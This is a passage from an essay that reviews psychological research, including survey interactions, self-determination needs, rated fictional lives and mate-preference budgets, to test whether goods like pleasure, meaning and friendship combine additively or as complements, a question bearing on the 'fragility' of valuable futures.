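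But the coefficient was negative. For each extra point on the five-point scales, pleasure added 0.55 to the well-being score, engagement 1.00 and meaning 0.95. The interaction of pleasure with engagement was −0.09, engagement with meaning −0.04, and pleasure with meaning zero. The three-way interaction was −0.06. If the scores are deviations from the average, as the size of the coefficients implies, someone one point above average on all three gains 2.50 from the separate effects and loses 0.19 to the interactions, so the full life adds about 8% less than the sum of its parts.

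The same numbers show that, in this sample, pleasure added less to well-being for people who had more engagement and meaning. Moving from one point below average on pleasure to one point above adds 1.16 for people who are a point below average on both engagement and meaning, but only 0.80 for people who are a point above average on both. A ceiling on the well-being questions could produce the same pattern, as it did in Catalonia, so the result is only weak evidence that the three are substitutes. It does not support the claim that they are complements.

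Neither study recorded how much pleasure, engagement or meaning people had. The questionnaire measures what people pursue, and Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't find out whether those who believe in pursuing pleasure experience more of it. Someone can go out of their way to feel euphoric because they rarely do.

### Balanced needs and necessary needs

Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, is worded more like the fragility thesis. It holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Its founders, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, wrote in 2000 that optimal development requires all three and that "one or two are not enough".

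In 2006, Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec reported that balance among the three needs predicted well-being beyond what each need contributed on its own. Later researchers applied the idea to exercise, as in *Well-being*, and to college volleyball. The usual measure of imbalance adds up the differences between each pair of needs, which for three needs is always twice the gap between the highest and the lowest.

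This makes it possible to work out what a balance effect implies. Suppose well-being is p times the sum of the three needs, minus q times the imbalance. The lowest need then has a weight of p + 2q, the middle one p and the highest p − 2q. If q is 0, the needs simply add up. If q is half of p, satisfying the highest need further does not raise well-being. A statistically significant balance effect shows only that q is above zero, so the size of q relative to p matters far more than whether the effect is significant.

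Diminishing returns also favour balance, so a balance effect doesn't have to come from complements. Suppose each of three needs adds the square root of its score to overall satisfaction. Someone who scores 4 on every need gets 6.00, while someone with the same total who scores 2, 4 and 6 gets 5.86. Sirgy and Wu (2013) explain the benefit of a balanced life this way in their chapter *The Pleasant Life, the Engaged Life, and the Meaningful Life*. They argue that people can get only so much satisfaction from a single domain and therefore have to be involved in several.

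Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, tested the theory's stronger claim that each need is necessary. They used necessary condition analysis, which looks for combinations that hardly ever occur, because they point out that regression is the wrong tool when it assumes that more of one ingredient can compensate for the absence of another. If relatedness is necessary for high life satisfaction, a graph of the two should have an empty corner where people with little relatedness and high satisfaction would be.

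They applied the method to 550 employees in Germany and to 417 in Britain and the United States, whom they surveyed twice. The results generally supported the claim that all three needs are necessary for motivation, life satisfaction and vigour at work. Unmet needs most strongly limited vigour and enjoyment of the work itself, which makes sense because someone who feels isolated at work may still have close friends elsewhere and a satisfying life.

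But an additive rule also leaves a corner empty. If life satisfaction is the average of three needs, each scored between 0 and 10, a person with no relatedness can't score above 6.7. Relatedness is then necessary for a score of 9, although its absence lowers the maximum by only a third. Under the fragility thesis, the limit would be near zero. The thesis therefore depends on how satisfied people with almost no relatedness can be, and they could be fairly satisfied even if relatedness is "necessary for optimal functioning."

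### Satisfaction multiplied by importance

Researchers have often tested "multiplicative" models of job satisfaction, but they use the word in a different sense. They multiply a person's satisfaction with each part of the job by how important the person considers that part, then add up the products. The result is a weighted sum in which each person has their own weights, so the parts of the job are still substitutes. If a person gets nothing from colleagues, that term falls to zero and the others don't change.

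Most early tests rejected these models. A 1984 analysis corrected for people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, and used better statistical methods than most earlier work. It found that multiplying by importance fitted significantly better than the additive alternatives for jobs, but not for life domains. One plausible reason is that people already take importance into account when they answer. Someone who cares little about money may be quite content with a low income, so weighting their answer by importance would count importance twice.

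The zero point causes trouble here as well. Suppose people rate satisfaction from 1 to 7 and importance from 1 to 5. Misery about a very important part of life then adds 1 × 5 = 5 to the total, while misery about a trivial part adds only 1 × 1 = 1, so the model scores the first as better. If satisfaction runs from −3 to 3 instead, the two contributions are −15 and −3, and the order is correct. The result of testing such a model can therefore depend on where the researcher put zero.

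Even if importance weighting had succeeded completely, it would have shown only that people disagree about which goods matter most. It would not have shown whether they judge goods as complements, because people who weight goods differently could all still be adding up each good's separate contribution.

### One severe problem in an otherwise good life

Moorhouse and MacAskill conjectured that a single severe problem, such as chronic pain or depression, can bring an otherwise excellent life down close to the median. The Catalan estimates roughly indicate how large such a fall might be. For a student one standard deviation above average on security and relationships, on knowledge and leisure, and on the group that includes health, the model predicts life satisfaction about one standard deviation above average. If the health group alone drops to two standard deviations below average, predicted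 satisfaction falls by 1.08, to almost exactly the average.

The conjecture is about right for this student, but the additive part of the model contributes 0.93 to the fall and the interaction only 0.15. A student with the same problem who was also one standard deviation below average on knowledge and leisure would lose 0.78. The student with the better life loses more, as a product rule predicts, but not much more, and the weighted sum alone would have brought that student down to the average.

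The example is only a stand-in for chronic pain because it uses teenagers' satisfaction with a mixture of health, living standards and achievements. A person can be in constant pain and still be satisfied with how they manage it. A proper test would compare people with and without chronic pain at several levels of how well the rest of their lives is going.

Severe depression may take away several goods at once, so it is a poor example of a single problem. Among Schueller and Seligman's respondents, people with more depressive symptoms scored lower on all three routes to happiness, with correlations of −0.23 for pleasure, −0.35 for engagement and −0.34 for meaning. Peterson and colleagues suspected that many in their "empty life" group were depressed, anxious or otherwise distressed.

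Pain and depression are also bad in themselves, apart from any good they remove. Chen and colleagues (2014) draw a similar distinction for psychological needs. When a need goes unmet, people miss out on growth, but when something actively frustrates it, they can become defensive and even mentally ill. A life with a great evil in it may fall near the median because the evil subtracts a lot from the total. This mechanism differs from the one in Yudkowsky's futures, where nothing hurts but a good is absent.

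### Causes, constituents and the choice of measure

Perhaps the most basic objection to using these surveys is that a life domain may cause a good life without being part of it. This objection fits self-determination theory, in which Deci and Ryan compare psychological needs, such as competence and relatedness, to the body's needs for oxygen, clean water and food. People need oxygen to live, but it isn't part of what makes a life worth living. If competence and relatedness are like oxygen in this way, evidence that people can't flourish without them is evidence only about the causes of a good life.

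Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Living Well*, suggest asking people why they want something to find out whether they value it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Someone might want wealth in order to be admired, and want to be admired in order to feel loved. Most people have no further answer when asked why they want to be loved, so by this test love is valuable for its own sake, unlike wealth.

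They also describe a study by Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan that compared people who had achieved intrinsic goals, such as personal growth and close relationships, with people who had achieved extrinsic ones, such as wealth, fame and good looks. Those who had achieved both kinds were no better off psychologically than those who had achieved only the intrinsic kind. Those who had achieved only the extrinsic kind did about as well as those who had achieved neither. Achieving extrinsic goals thus made no difference, whether or not people had also achieved intrinsic ones. If the two kinds were complements, extrinsic goals would have added more for people who had achieved intrinsic ones. The study provides little evidence about how two intrinsic goods combine, which is the case that matters for fragility.

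Some researchers model causes and domains separately. *The determinants of life satisfaction among Chilean workers* uses a model in which circumstances such as income affect satisfaction with particular domains, which in turn affects life satisfaction. If health and income interact to produce a satisfying social life, that interaction belongs to the first step. This separation helps, but domains also affect one another. Good health makes leisure more enjoyable, so an interaction between satisfaction with health and satisfaction with leisure could still be causal.

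Life satisfaction, the top layer, may itself not be the right measure of how good a life is. A single overall question leaves each person to weigh the parts of their own life. Schueller and Seligman describe this as making people the ultimate judges of their own happiness, and contrast it with objective approaches, which list valuable things in advance whether or not the person values them. In their data, the two approaches give different results for pleasure. People who pursued pleasure more were more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.28) but had somewhat less education (−0.13) and lower-ranked jobs (−0.09). Pursuing engagement and pursuing meaning were each positively correlated with all three.

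A composite score avoids relying on one answer, but the researcher has to decide how to combine its parts. Schueller and Seligman gave equal weight to life satisfaction, happiness, positive feelings and the absence of negative feelings, noting that researchers don't agree on the right weights. The three-way interaction just missed significance with all four parts in the score (p = 0.054) and was significant when negative feelings were left out. A composite also can't test whether its own parts are complements, because the result depends on the formula. Adding satisfaction and positive feelings means that a person with no positive feelings still gets full credit for satisfaction, while multiplying them would give that person a score of zero.

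A single overall question at least lets respondents combine the parts however they like, but their answers may leave out goods they don't think of or don't experience as missing. For example, someone whose partner secretly despises them may report high satisfaction with both their marriage and their life, even though on many views they lack an important good.

### Moods, and how few people lack a good

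A cheerful person tends to give high ratings on every question, which makes the domains look more closely tied to life satisfaction than they are. Researchers have long disagreed about whether satisfaction with the domains influences life satisfaction or the reverse. Two studies from the 1990s found that general satisfaction affects how people feel about their jobs and their leisure. For marriage, one study found that the marriage influences life satisfaction, and the other found influence in both directions.

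Mood doesn't fully explain why satisfaction with particular domains predicts life satisfaction. In the Chilean study, satisfaction with money, privacy, leisure, family life, health and work each predicted life satisfaction after a control for personality traits, with money and privacy mattering least. *Beyond Hedonism* (2022), which uses data from over 9,000 students in 48 nations, distinguishes satisfaction with a domain from mood by using separate questions about feeling happy, cheerful, angry, sad and worried. Such controls help more with estimating how much each domain matters than with estimating interactions, because mood can make domains appear to interact when they don't. Suppose every domain answer mostly reflects mood, and life satisfaction rises ever more steeply as mood improves. The product of two domain answers is then roughly the square of mood, so it will predict life satisfaction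 even if the domains don't interact. The Catalan model partly guards against this by including squared terms, but the regressions of pleasure, engagement and meaning had none.

The shortage of people who lack a good is harder to fix. In the 2005 study, the average score for pursuing pleasure was 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about four of the 845 respondents would have had the lowest possible score, and even they presumably had some pleasure in their lives. Fewer still would have had the lowest score on engagement or meaning.

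So few people scored near zero that a product rule would be hard to detect. Suppose life satisfaction were the product of the three scores, with zero at the bottom of the scale. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, and ignoring the correlations among the scores, the pairwise interactions should explain 0.015 of the variation, about an eighth as much as the separate effects. If true zero is one point lower, because people who give the bottom answer still have some pleasure, the figure falls to 0.007. The researchers found 0.004. A sample of 845 would probably have detected 0.015 if the answers were free of error, but it could easily have missed 0.007.

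The three-way interaction doesn't fit a product rule either. Under the same assumptions it should explain less than 0.001 of the variance, but the 2005 study found 0.006. If the finding isn't due to chance, something else produced it, such as a curve in the answer scale or a cluster of distressed people at the bottom.

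## Experiments in which people rate described lives and bundles

Almost everyone who answers a life-satisfaction survey has some pleasure and some friends, but researchers can describe a person who lacks either. They can also describe every combination of ingredients, including those that rarely occur in real lives. Readers may still imagine things that a description leaves out. For instance, some who read about a cruel man who feels wonderful will suspect that he doesn't.

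### Parallel lines and fans

The best-developed method for such experiments comes from Norman Anderson's information integration theory. In this theory, a person gives each piece of information a private value, combines the values into one judgement, and reports that judgement as a rating. Anderson (2016) holds in *Information Integration Theory* that three rules (adding, averaging and multiplying) cover judgements in most areas of psychology.

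To find out which rule people use, the researcher pairs every level of one ingredient with every level of another. Suppose people rate nine lives, and that the three levels of pleasure and the three levels of knowledge are worth 1, 2 and 4 to them:

| Worth of the knowledge | Ratings as pleasure rises, if people add | Ratings as pleasure rises, if people multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
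| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 8 | 4, 8, 16 |

If people add, going from the least pleasure to the most is worth 3 points in every row, and a graph with one line per row shows parallel lines. If they multiply, the same step is worth 3, 6 or 12 points, depending on the row, and the lines spread out like a fan. These lines meet, if extended to the left, where pleasure is worth nothing. The researcher doesn't need to know the values in advance, because they can use the column averages to work out how far apart the levels of pleasure are.

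The implications for the fragility thesis depend on whether the lines meet at a life with no pleasure or only at a level far below that.

Many of Anderson's own examples produce parallel lines when plotted. Schoolchildren and college students judged how naughty a child was for throwing a rock at another child. The thrower had one of three intentions and caused one of four degrees of harm. Malice added about as much blame when the harm was slight as when it was severe. For judgements of gambles, the lines fan out, because a better chance of winning matters more when the prize is bigger.

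In another experiment, participants rated imaginary people described by pairs of adjectives. Most people feel strongly that such adjectives change each other's meaning, so that "preoccupied" means something different about an earnest person than about an unproductive one. But the lines were still parallel, even when participants first wrote a paragraph about the person in their own words. Anderson concludes that each adjective kept the same value whichever adjective it was paired with. Birnbaum disagreed, as the title of his *Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* suggests. If Anderson is right, people can be convinced that the parts of a whole change one another even when their ratings are just the sum of the parts. Philosophers who believe in Moore's organic unities rely on a similar conviction about pleasure and knowledge.

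It is harder to tell how people combine three ingredients than two, because one may be a precondition for the other two, as in the rule x(y + z). Corstjens and Gautschi (1983) compared this rule with plain addition in *Conjoint Analysis*, and tests based on order and tests based on fitting models gave conflicting results in a number of cases.

Anderson also has people practise on the items before he uses their ratings. He shows them examples slightly better and slightly worse than anything they will have to judge, and they place these at the two ends of the scale. This keeps their ratings of the real items away from the ends. Researchers who study happiness usually ask for one rating of one life, without any practice.

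### Averaging, and how it imitates complements

When every description contains two equally important ingredients, averaging looks like adding, because the average is half the sum and the lines are parallel under both rules. The two rules differ when an ingredient is added. Suppose a life contains a friendship worth 9, and the researcher adds a hobby worth 6. The sum rises from 9 to 15, while the average falls to 7.5. For someone who averages, the same hobby would improve a life otherwise worth 2. No rescaling can turn this into addition, because the hobby lowers the rating of the first life and raises the rating of the second.

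Averaging can also produce ratings that look like the result of multiplying. Anderson reports that people often give bad information more weight than good, and unequal weights make the lines non-parallel. Suppose friendship and knowledge are each worth 9 if a life has them and 1 if it doesn't, and that lacking a good counts three times as much as having it. A life with both then averages 9, a life with neither averages 1, and a life with only one averages (9 + 3 × 1)/4 = 3. This weighted average gives the same ratings of 1, 3, 3 and 9 that fitted a product rule perfectly in the earlier example.

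A researcher can distinguish averaging from multiplying by including descriptions that mention friendship but not knowledge. Someone who averages already rates that life 9 and won't rate it higher on learning that it also contains knowledge, whereas someone who multiplies would. Without such descriptions, a fan-shaped pattern in the ratings could arise because people treat the goods as complements or because they pay extra attention to whatever is wrong with a life.

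Averaging is hard to believe as an account of what makes lives good, since it implies that adding a pleasant hobby can make a very good life worse. But it may be a very common habit of judgement.

### One option alone or two side by side

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24, plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set therefore had seven more intact pieces.

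| | Price when students saw one set | Price when students saw both |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pieces, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| 40 pieces, 31 intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only one set offered about $9 less for the larger one. Students who saw both offered about $2 more for it.

Averaging explains why students who saw only one set priced the larger set lower, because its typical piece is worse. Hsee argues more generally that people who judge something in isolation rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, which also covers cases where there is nothing to average. In another experiment, students who saw one serving of ice cream offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a 5-ounce cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. When students saw both servings, the preference again reversed, and they offered $1.56 for the 7 ounces and $1.85 for the 8. Few people know whether 8 ounces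 of ice cream is a lot, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full or that a saucer is broken.

Something similar may happen when people read about one of Yudkowsky's flawed futures. It's hard to judge how good a billion years of pleasure across a galaxy would be, but easy to see that nobody there has any friends. People who read about only that future may therefore judge it mostly by what is missing. Its size would count for more if they compared it with a small, short-lived civilisation that lacks nothing. This is a guess, since Hsee tested cups and saucers, but it is a reason to distrust ratings from people who saw a flawed world with nothing to compare it to.

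Hsee thinks side-by-side judgements track the objective quality of the options more closely, but separate judgements often better predict how much people will enjoy what they get, since someone eating an ice cream isn't usually comparing it with another. Side-by-side judgements seem more relevant to the fragility thesis, which is about how much better one future is than another, not how satisfied someone would be with either. But if two descriptions shown together differ in only one respect, people may assume that the researcher wants them to treat that difference as important.

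### Lives with extra years

People judge whole lives much as they judge dinnerware. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) had people rate the lives of fictional characters. One character, described in LitCharts' guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, was Jen, who never married or had children, was extremely happy, and died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, at 30 in one version and 60 in another. Other versions added five years to her life that were pleasant but less happy than the rest.

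Participants rated the wonderful life higher without the extra years. Diener and his co-authors call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They found the reverse for terrible lives, which participants rated as more desirable if moderately bad years followed the terrible ones. They call this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived Stalin's labour camps.

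Of three simple ways to combine the values of a life's years, only averaging fits both effects. If a wonderful year is worth 9 and a pleasant one 6, adding five pleasant years to 30 wonderful ones lowers the average from 9 to about 8.6 but raises the sum from 270 to 300. A sum also fails to fit the ratings of the terrible life, because adding bad years would lower it, and people did not rate the longer life as worse. Multiplying the years, with each as a factor between 0 and 1 as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, fits the James Dean effect because any imperfect year lowers the product. But adding bad years to the terrible life lowers the product too, which again contradicts the ratings.

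People seem to give the end of a life extra weight, so a plain average over the years, which ignores their order, isn't quite right either. Diener and his co-authors found a weaker effect when they put the moderate years in the middle of the life instead of at the end.

One could defend these ratings as a considered view about the shape of a life. Perhaps decline is bad in itself and recovery is good, which would make the stages of a life complements of a sort. The neglect of duration is harder to defend. People rated a happy life of 30 years about as highly as one of 60, yet hardly anyone would be indifferent to whether they themselves died at 30 or 60.

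### When the bad news comes after death

In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) varied what happened after a person's death while keeping the life itself the same. Each of 68 students rated 18 short life stories from 0 to 100 and couldn't look back at earlier answers. In one story, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. A second version adds that the drug later turned out to cause birth defects and to have done more harm than good. In another pair, José spends forty years in prison as a traitor, and in one version his country honours him after his death.

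| | How good the life is | How much happiness it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Alex, up to his death | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| Alex, discredited afterwards | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| José, up to his death | 24.6 | 30.0 |
| José, honoured afterwards | 46.1 | 38.8 |

Alex and José never learn what happened, so adding up their experiences can't explain how good the students rated their lives. The students also weren't just rating how good a story each life made. When Rozin and Stellar asked 38 other students how interesting each life would be as a film or book, the answers had almost no relation to the ratings of goodness (a correlation of 0.06).

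Alex's case resembles Yudkowsky's mind that only feels it has made a great discovery. How much of the life's value remains depends on which point on the scale marks a life of no value. The bottom of the scale was "as bad as possible", which is presumably much worse than worthless. The discredited life has 67% of the value of the other if 0 nevertheless marks no value, and 22% if 50 does.

The students probably also marked Alex's life down because his drug hurt people. They gave 68.1 to an ordinary life with a wife, two children, a job and fly-fishing. Alex had a wife and children too, along with decades of praise, yet his discredited life scored ten points lower. If the students had only discounted his achievement, they should have rated his life about the same as the ordinary one.

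The happiness ratings are stranger, because news that Alex never heard lowered them by 13 points, about half as much as it lowered ratings of the life's goodness. Rozin and Stellar suggest a halo effect, in which a changed overall impression of the life affects the answer to every question about it. They add that some participants may not have understood happiness as the sum of what a person experiences.

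### Whether a wrongdoer can be happy

Experimental philosophers have studied that second possibility in detail. Psychologists usually define happiness as a lot of positive feeling, little negative feeling and satisfaction with one's life. If ordinary people also think a person must live a morally good life to be happy, pleasant feelings and moral worth may be complements, at least in what people call happiness.

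In *The Good in Happiness*, Phillips, Nyholm and Liao (2014) told 182 students about a doctor named Richard, who finds his work upsetting at times but deeply fulfilling. Some students read that he treated the wounded in a Red Cross hospital, and others read that he carried out executions and painful experiments in a Nazi death camp. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that Richard is happy averaged 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the death camp doctor.

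Readers might have thought the two doctors felt differently, so in another study everyone read the same story, about a gay man named Bruce who is content with his new relationship. Students who considered his lifestyle immoral rated him less happy than other students did (3.83 versus 5.02), but not significantly more distressed. With only 71 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in distress.

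The result that looks most like complementarity comes from a study about a woman named Maria, who either works hard to raise her family or does anything to climb the social ladder in Los Angeles. Some people read that Maria had pleasant feelings and were asked whether she was happy. Others read that she had unpleasant feelings and were asked whether she was unhappy. The first group called the good mother happy but tended not to say the same of the climber, while the second group called both equally unhappy. Moral worth thus seemed to matter only when Maria felt good, as one would expect if people multiplied moral worth by pleasant feeling. But as Phillips and colleagues point out, the difference between the groups could come from either the feelings or the question.

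Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017), in *True Happiness*, separated feelings from happiness more carefully. In all the experiments below, the stories gave good and bad people the same feelings and the same satisfaction with life:

| Experiment | Statement | Morally good life | Morally bad life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person reads one story | "is happy" | 6.34 | 5.44 |
| Each person reads both stories | "is happy" | 6.48 | 5.63 |
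| After a lecture on happiness | "is happy" | 6.27 | 3.88 |
| Matched statements | "is happy" | 6.59 | 5.87 |
| Matched statements | "feels good" | 6.60 | 6.57 |

The last two rows show a significant interaction between moral worth and the wording of the question (p = 0.021). Immorality lowered ratings of "is happy" by 0.72 points and ratings of "feels good" by 0.03, a difference of 0.69. With 203 participants the estimate is rough, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The experiment didn't vary how good the people in the stories felt, so it can't show whether moral worth adds more to a pleasant life than to an unpleasant one.

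Unlike the less-is-better effect, the effect of morality persists when people can compare the two stories. It was nearly as large when people read both stories (0.85 points) as when they read one (0.90). Researchers who study happiness showed it as much as everyone else.

The explanations people gave are less reassuring, because about 48% of them appealed to a difference in how the two characters felt, although the stories described the same feelings. Only about 22% treated morality as directly relevant to happiness. The results above also exclude about a third of those who read both stories, because they denied that a character felt good, rarely felt bad or was satisfied. Including them made the evidence for an effect of morality much stronger, by more than the larger sample would explain, which suggests that many readers don't believe an immoral person can be content.

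### A rule about goods or a rule about a word

Phillips and colleagues proposed in 2014 that being happy, in the ordinary sense, means having positive feelings when one ought to have them. If this were a rule about how goods combine, it would resemble Hurka's radical hybrid theories, and a contented villain should be rated close to the bottom for happiness. But in most of the 2017 experiments, people on average agreed that the wrongdoers were happy. Ratings of wrongdoers also varied more (a standard deviation of 1.62, against 1.09 for good people), as they would if a minority refused to call a bad person happy and most others ignored the person's morality.

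Another of the 2017 experiments is hard to reconcile with any rule that multiplies good feelings by moral worth. One group read about a shallow liar who used others to get ahead, and another read about an equally contented white supremacist devoted to violent terrorism. Participants rated the terrorist happier, at 5.74 against 5.23. Phillips and colleagues suggest that his life might seem to be structured by a deeper meaning that the liar's lacks. The result also counts against the idea that people rate wrongdoers as less happy simply because calling someone happy is a compliment, which they withhold from those they dislike. So does the lecture experiment, in which some participants first heard that happiness makes people selfish and unhealthy. They valued happiness less afterwards but were no more willing to call wrongdoers happy.

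Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the morality out of happiness*, challenge the idea that the ordinary concept of happiness has a large moral component. Wrongdoing as extreme as child abuse may make readers think the wrongdoer must be disturbed or distressed. Experiments with wrongdoing that the wrongdoer's own society approved of, such as slavery and tribal warfare, avoid this problem. In these experiments, bad character had no effect on whether people called someone happy or said the person was doing well, but it made a large majority much less willing to say the person had a good life.

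The same flaw can therefore lower a life's rating a great deal or not at all, depending on which word the question uses. "A good life" may mean a life that is good for the person living it, which *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues) distinguishes from a morally good one, or it may cover everything that matters in a life. Someone could say that a contented slaveholder is happy and doing well but doesn't have a good life, and still think that each good in that life contributes as much as it would in anyone else's.

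## Choices between a missing good and more of an abundant one

Whether people call a contented wrongdoer happy depends a lot on how researchers word the question, but choices between goods depend less on what words mean. If someone with plenty of pleasure and few friends would give up a lot of pleasure for one more friend, that shows how they weigh the two. A product rule predicts that no amount of extra pleasure can make up for having no friends at all.

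Researchers can't deprive people of goods such as friendship, so nearly all the choices they have studied are hypothetical. Most also involve goods that are scarce rather than absent, which is a bigger problem for testing the fragility thesis.

### Designing a partner on a small budget

Some of the clearest experiments on scarcity are about romantic partners. In *The Necessities and Luxuries of Mate Preferences* (2002), Li, Bailey and colleagues asked 71 adults waiting for flights at O'Hare airport to design an ideal marriage partner by spending "mate dollars" on ten traits. Each dollar raised the partner by ten percentiles on one trait, so reaching the 80th percentile for creativity cost $8. Each person designed three partners, with budgets of $20, $40 and $60. A partner at the top on all ten traits would have cost $100.

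The researchers wanted to compare how people spend their first $20 with how they spend another $20 once they already have $40. For the second figure, they subtracted what each person bought with $40 from what the same person bought with $60. These are five of the ten traits:

| Trait | Women, first $20 | Women, last $20 | Men, first $20 | Men, last $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 20.6% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 7.1% |
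| Physical attractiveness | 10.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 7.2% |
| Yearly income | 16.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| Creativity | 2.8% | 10.7% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| Talents outside work | 1.6% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 10.2% |

Economists call a good a necessity if people spend a smaller share of their money on it as they get richer, and a luxury if they spend a larger share. By this test, intelligence was a necessity for both sexes, income was a necessity for women, and attractiveness was a necessity for men. Creativity was a luxury for both sexes.

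In older surveys, by contrast, which gave people no budget, men put good looks about twelfth out of fourteen traits. Li and colleagues suspect that people who judge one trait at a time assume the others will be acceptable, much as they rarely think about oxygen because they always have enough. If so, people asked how important various goods are will tend to underrate the ones they have never had to go without.

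The pattern has held up fairly well. In a second experiment, 178 students chose among five traits. Men's spending on attractiveness fell from 31% of the first $20 to 24% of the last $20, and both sexes roughly doubled the share they spent on creativity. Women's spending on social level fell from 27% to 22%, a drop that wasn't quite significant after correcting for the number of tests. *Mate Preference Necessities in Long- and Short-Term Mating* (Li, 2007) gave people only a small budget and again replicated the 2002 findings. *Trade-Offs and Psychological Mechanisms* extended the method to short-term partners, in whom women as well as men treat physical attractiveness as a necessity.

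That last result suggests that whether a trait is a necessity depends on what the partner is for. Li and colleagues' explanation for long-term partners is also about what the traits cause. They argue that, in evolutionary terms, most of a woman's other traits bring a man no offspring if she is infertile. They describe the resources a man actually provides as the product of his status, which makes him able to provide, and his kindness, which makes him willing. These traits are complements in producing children or resources, but that doesn't establish whether kindness and status multiply in the value of a relationship.

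### Which elasticities fit the spending

If people simply added up percentiles, with a fixed weight for each trait, they would put $10 into their favourite trait, $10 into the next and nothing into the other eight. A fifth of all purchases on the small budget would then be at the maximum. In the airport experiment, only 0.3% were. People who design partners therefore don't treat traits as perfect substitutes. (The second experiment can't show this, because each further dollar spent on a trait bought a smaller improvement. Even someone who added up percentiles would have spread the money around.)

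The spending is also hard to reconcile with people multiplying all ten traits together. Someone who did that would have to buy at least one step of each trait, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Each step cost $1, or 5% of the $20 budget. Women spent an average of 1.6%, or 32 cents, on talents outside work, so at least two thirds of them must have bought none. They spent the money on other traits instead, which would make no sense if a partner without talents were worthless to them. This argument holds only if the bottom percentile is close to a true zero, which is plausible for special talents but not for intelligence, since the least intelligent person in a population still has some.

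An elasticity of 1 or less between every pair of traits seems wrong, as does an infinite one, and no single elasticity in between fits either. Under the formula with a single elasticity, people divide their money in the same proportions whatever their budget. Men spent 21% of their first $20 on attractiveness, so they should have spent 21% of their last $20 on it too, but they spent 7%.

One way to repair the formula is to add minimum levels. Suppose attractiveness counts only above the third step, where it multiplies with everything else with a weight of 0.1. The elasticity of substitution between attractiveness and the rest is then about 0.33 for a partner at the fourth step and 0.7 for one at the ninth. Under this formula, a trait is very hard to replace when it is barely adequate and becomes easier to replace as it grows plentiful. A partner at or below the minimum has no value, which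 is a small-scale version of the fragility thesis.

But an additive rule can produce necessities too. Suppose that successive dollars spent on attractiveness add 10, 6, 3 and 1 points to a partner's value, while every dollar spent on creativity adds 4. People would then spend their first $2 on attractiveness and any further dollars on creativity. Attractiveness would be a necessity and creativity a luxury, even though neither affects the other's value. So we can't tell from a falling share of spending whether people use this rule or one with minimum levels.

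### Minimum standards and refused trades

Li and colleagues looked for minimum levels more directly in a third experiment. They told 58 students that interviewers had sorted a group of young adults into thirds on attractiveness, social level, kindness, liveliness and creativity. Each student then accepted or rejected 30 of these people as possible marriage partners. The screen showed only a name at first. Students could click on a trait to see which third the person was in, but were told to click as little as possible.

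Men looked up attractiveness first for about 13 of the 30 people. Women started with social level for about 10 and with kindness for about 9. When men were choosing, moving from the bottom third to the middle third in attractiveness raised a person's chances more than moving from the middle to the top. The same was true of social level when women were choosing. Kindness mattered to both sexes, but being kinder than average instead of average helped about as much as being average instead of unkind.

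This looks like a cut-off rule, where people first reject anyone who falls short on an essential trait and only then consider the rest. If people use such a rule, being kind shouldn't improve the chances of someone who has already failed on looks. The analysis couldn't test this, because it gave each trait its own curve and included no interactions between traits. The order of clicking doesn't show that students used a cut-off rule either, because a student who adds up traits and wants to decide quickly will also look up the trait they weigh most heavily first and stop if the answer is bad enough.

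A student can also reject a candidate without judging them worthless. With 29 others to consider, the student could reasonably hold out for someone better. People may apply a strict minimum to one good to save the effort of weighing everything, or because they know alternatives are easy to find, but neither reason applies to a choice between whole futures.

*What Do People Want?*, a large survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), let respondents mark a choice between two aspects of life as not making sense. They could select from a list of reasons drawn from pilot answers, including that the two aspects "go hand in hand", so that one can't change without the other, that an aspect didn't apply to their life, or that the two were too similar. Some people in the pilot had objected because both options made their lives worse. None of these reasons for refusing a trade implies that no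 amount of one good could make up for losing another. The "hand in hand" reason is about causation, and it shows that some people struggle to imagine a change in one good with everything else held fixed, as the question requires.

### Small trades near one's present life

The 2025 survey is part of a research programme that aims to find out what people want from life by having them choose between small improvements. The earlier study, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and presented more than 4,600 Americans with pairs of options. One option might slightly improve a person's health over the next four years, while the other made their family much happier. The researchers varied the aspects and amounts at random, and worked out from the choices how much a small improvement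 in each aspect was worth relative to the others.

Happiness and life satisfaction ranked near the top, but respondents gave at least as much weight to several aspects that surveys rarely measure, including their family's well-being, financial and physical security, a sense of meaning, and freedom of choice. So people don't treat pleasure as the only good, or at least don't choose as if it were. The fragility thesis requires at least this, because value must have more than one dimension to lose one and keep the rest.

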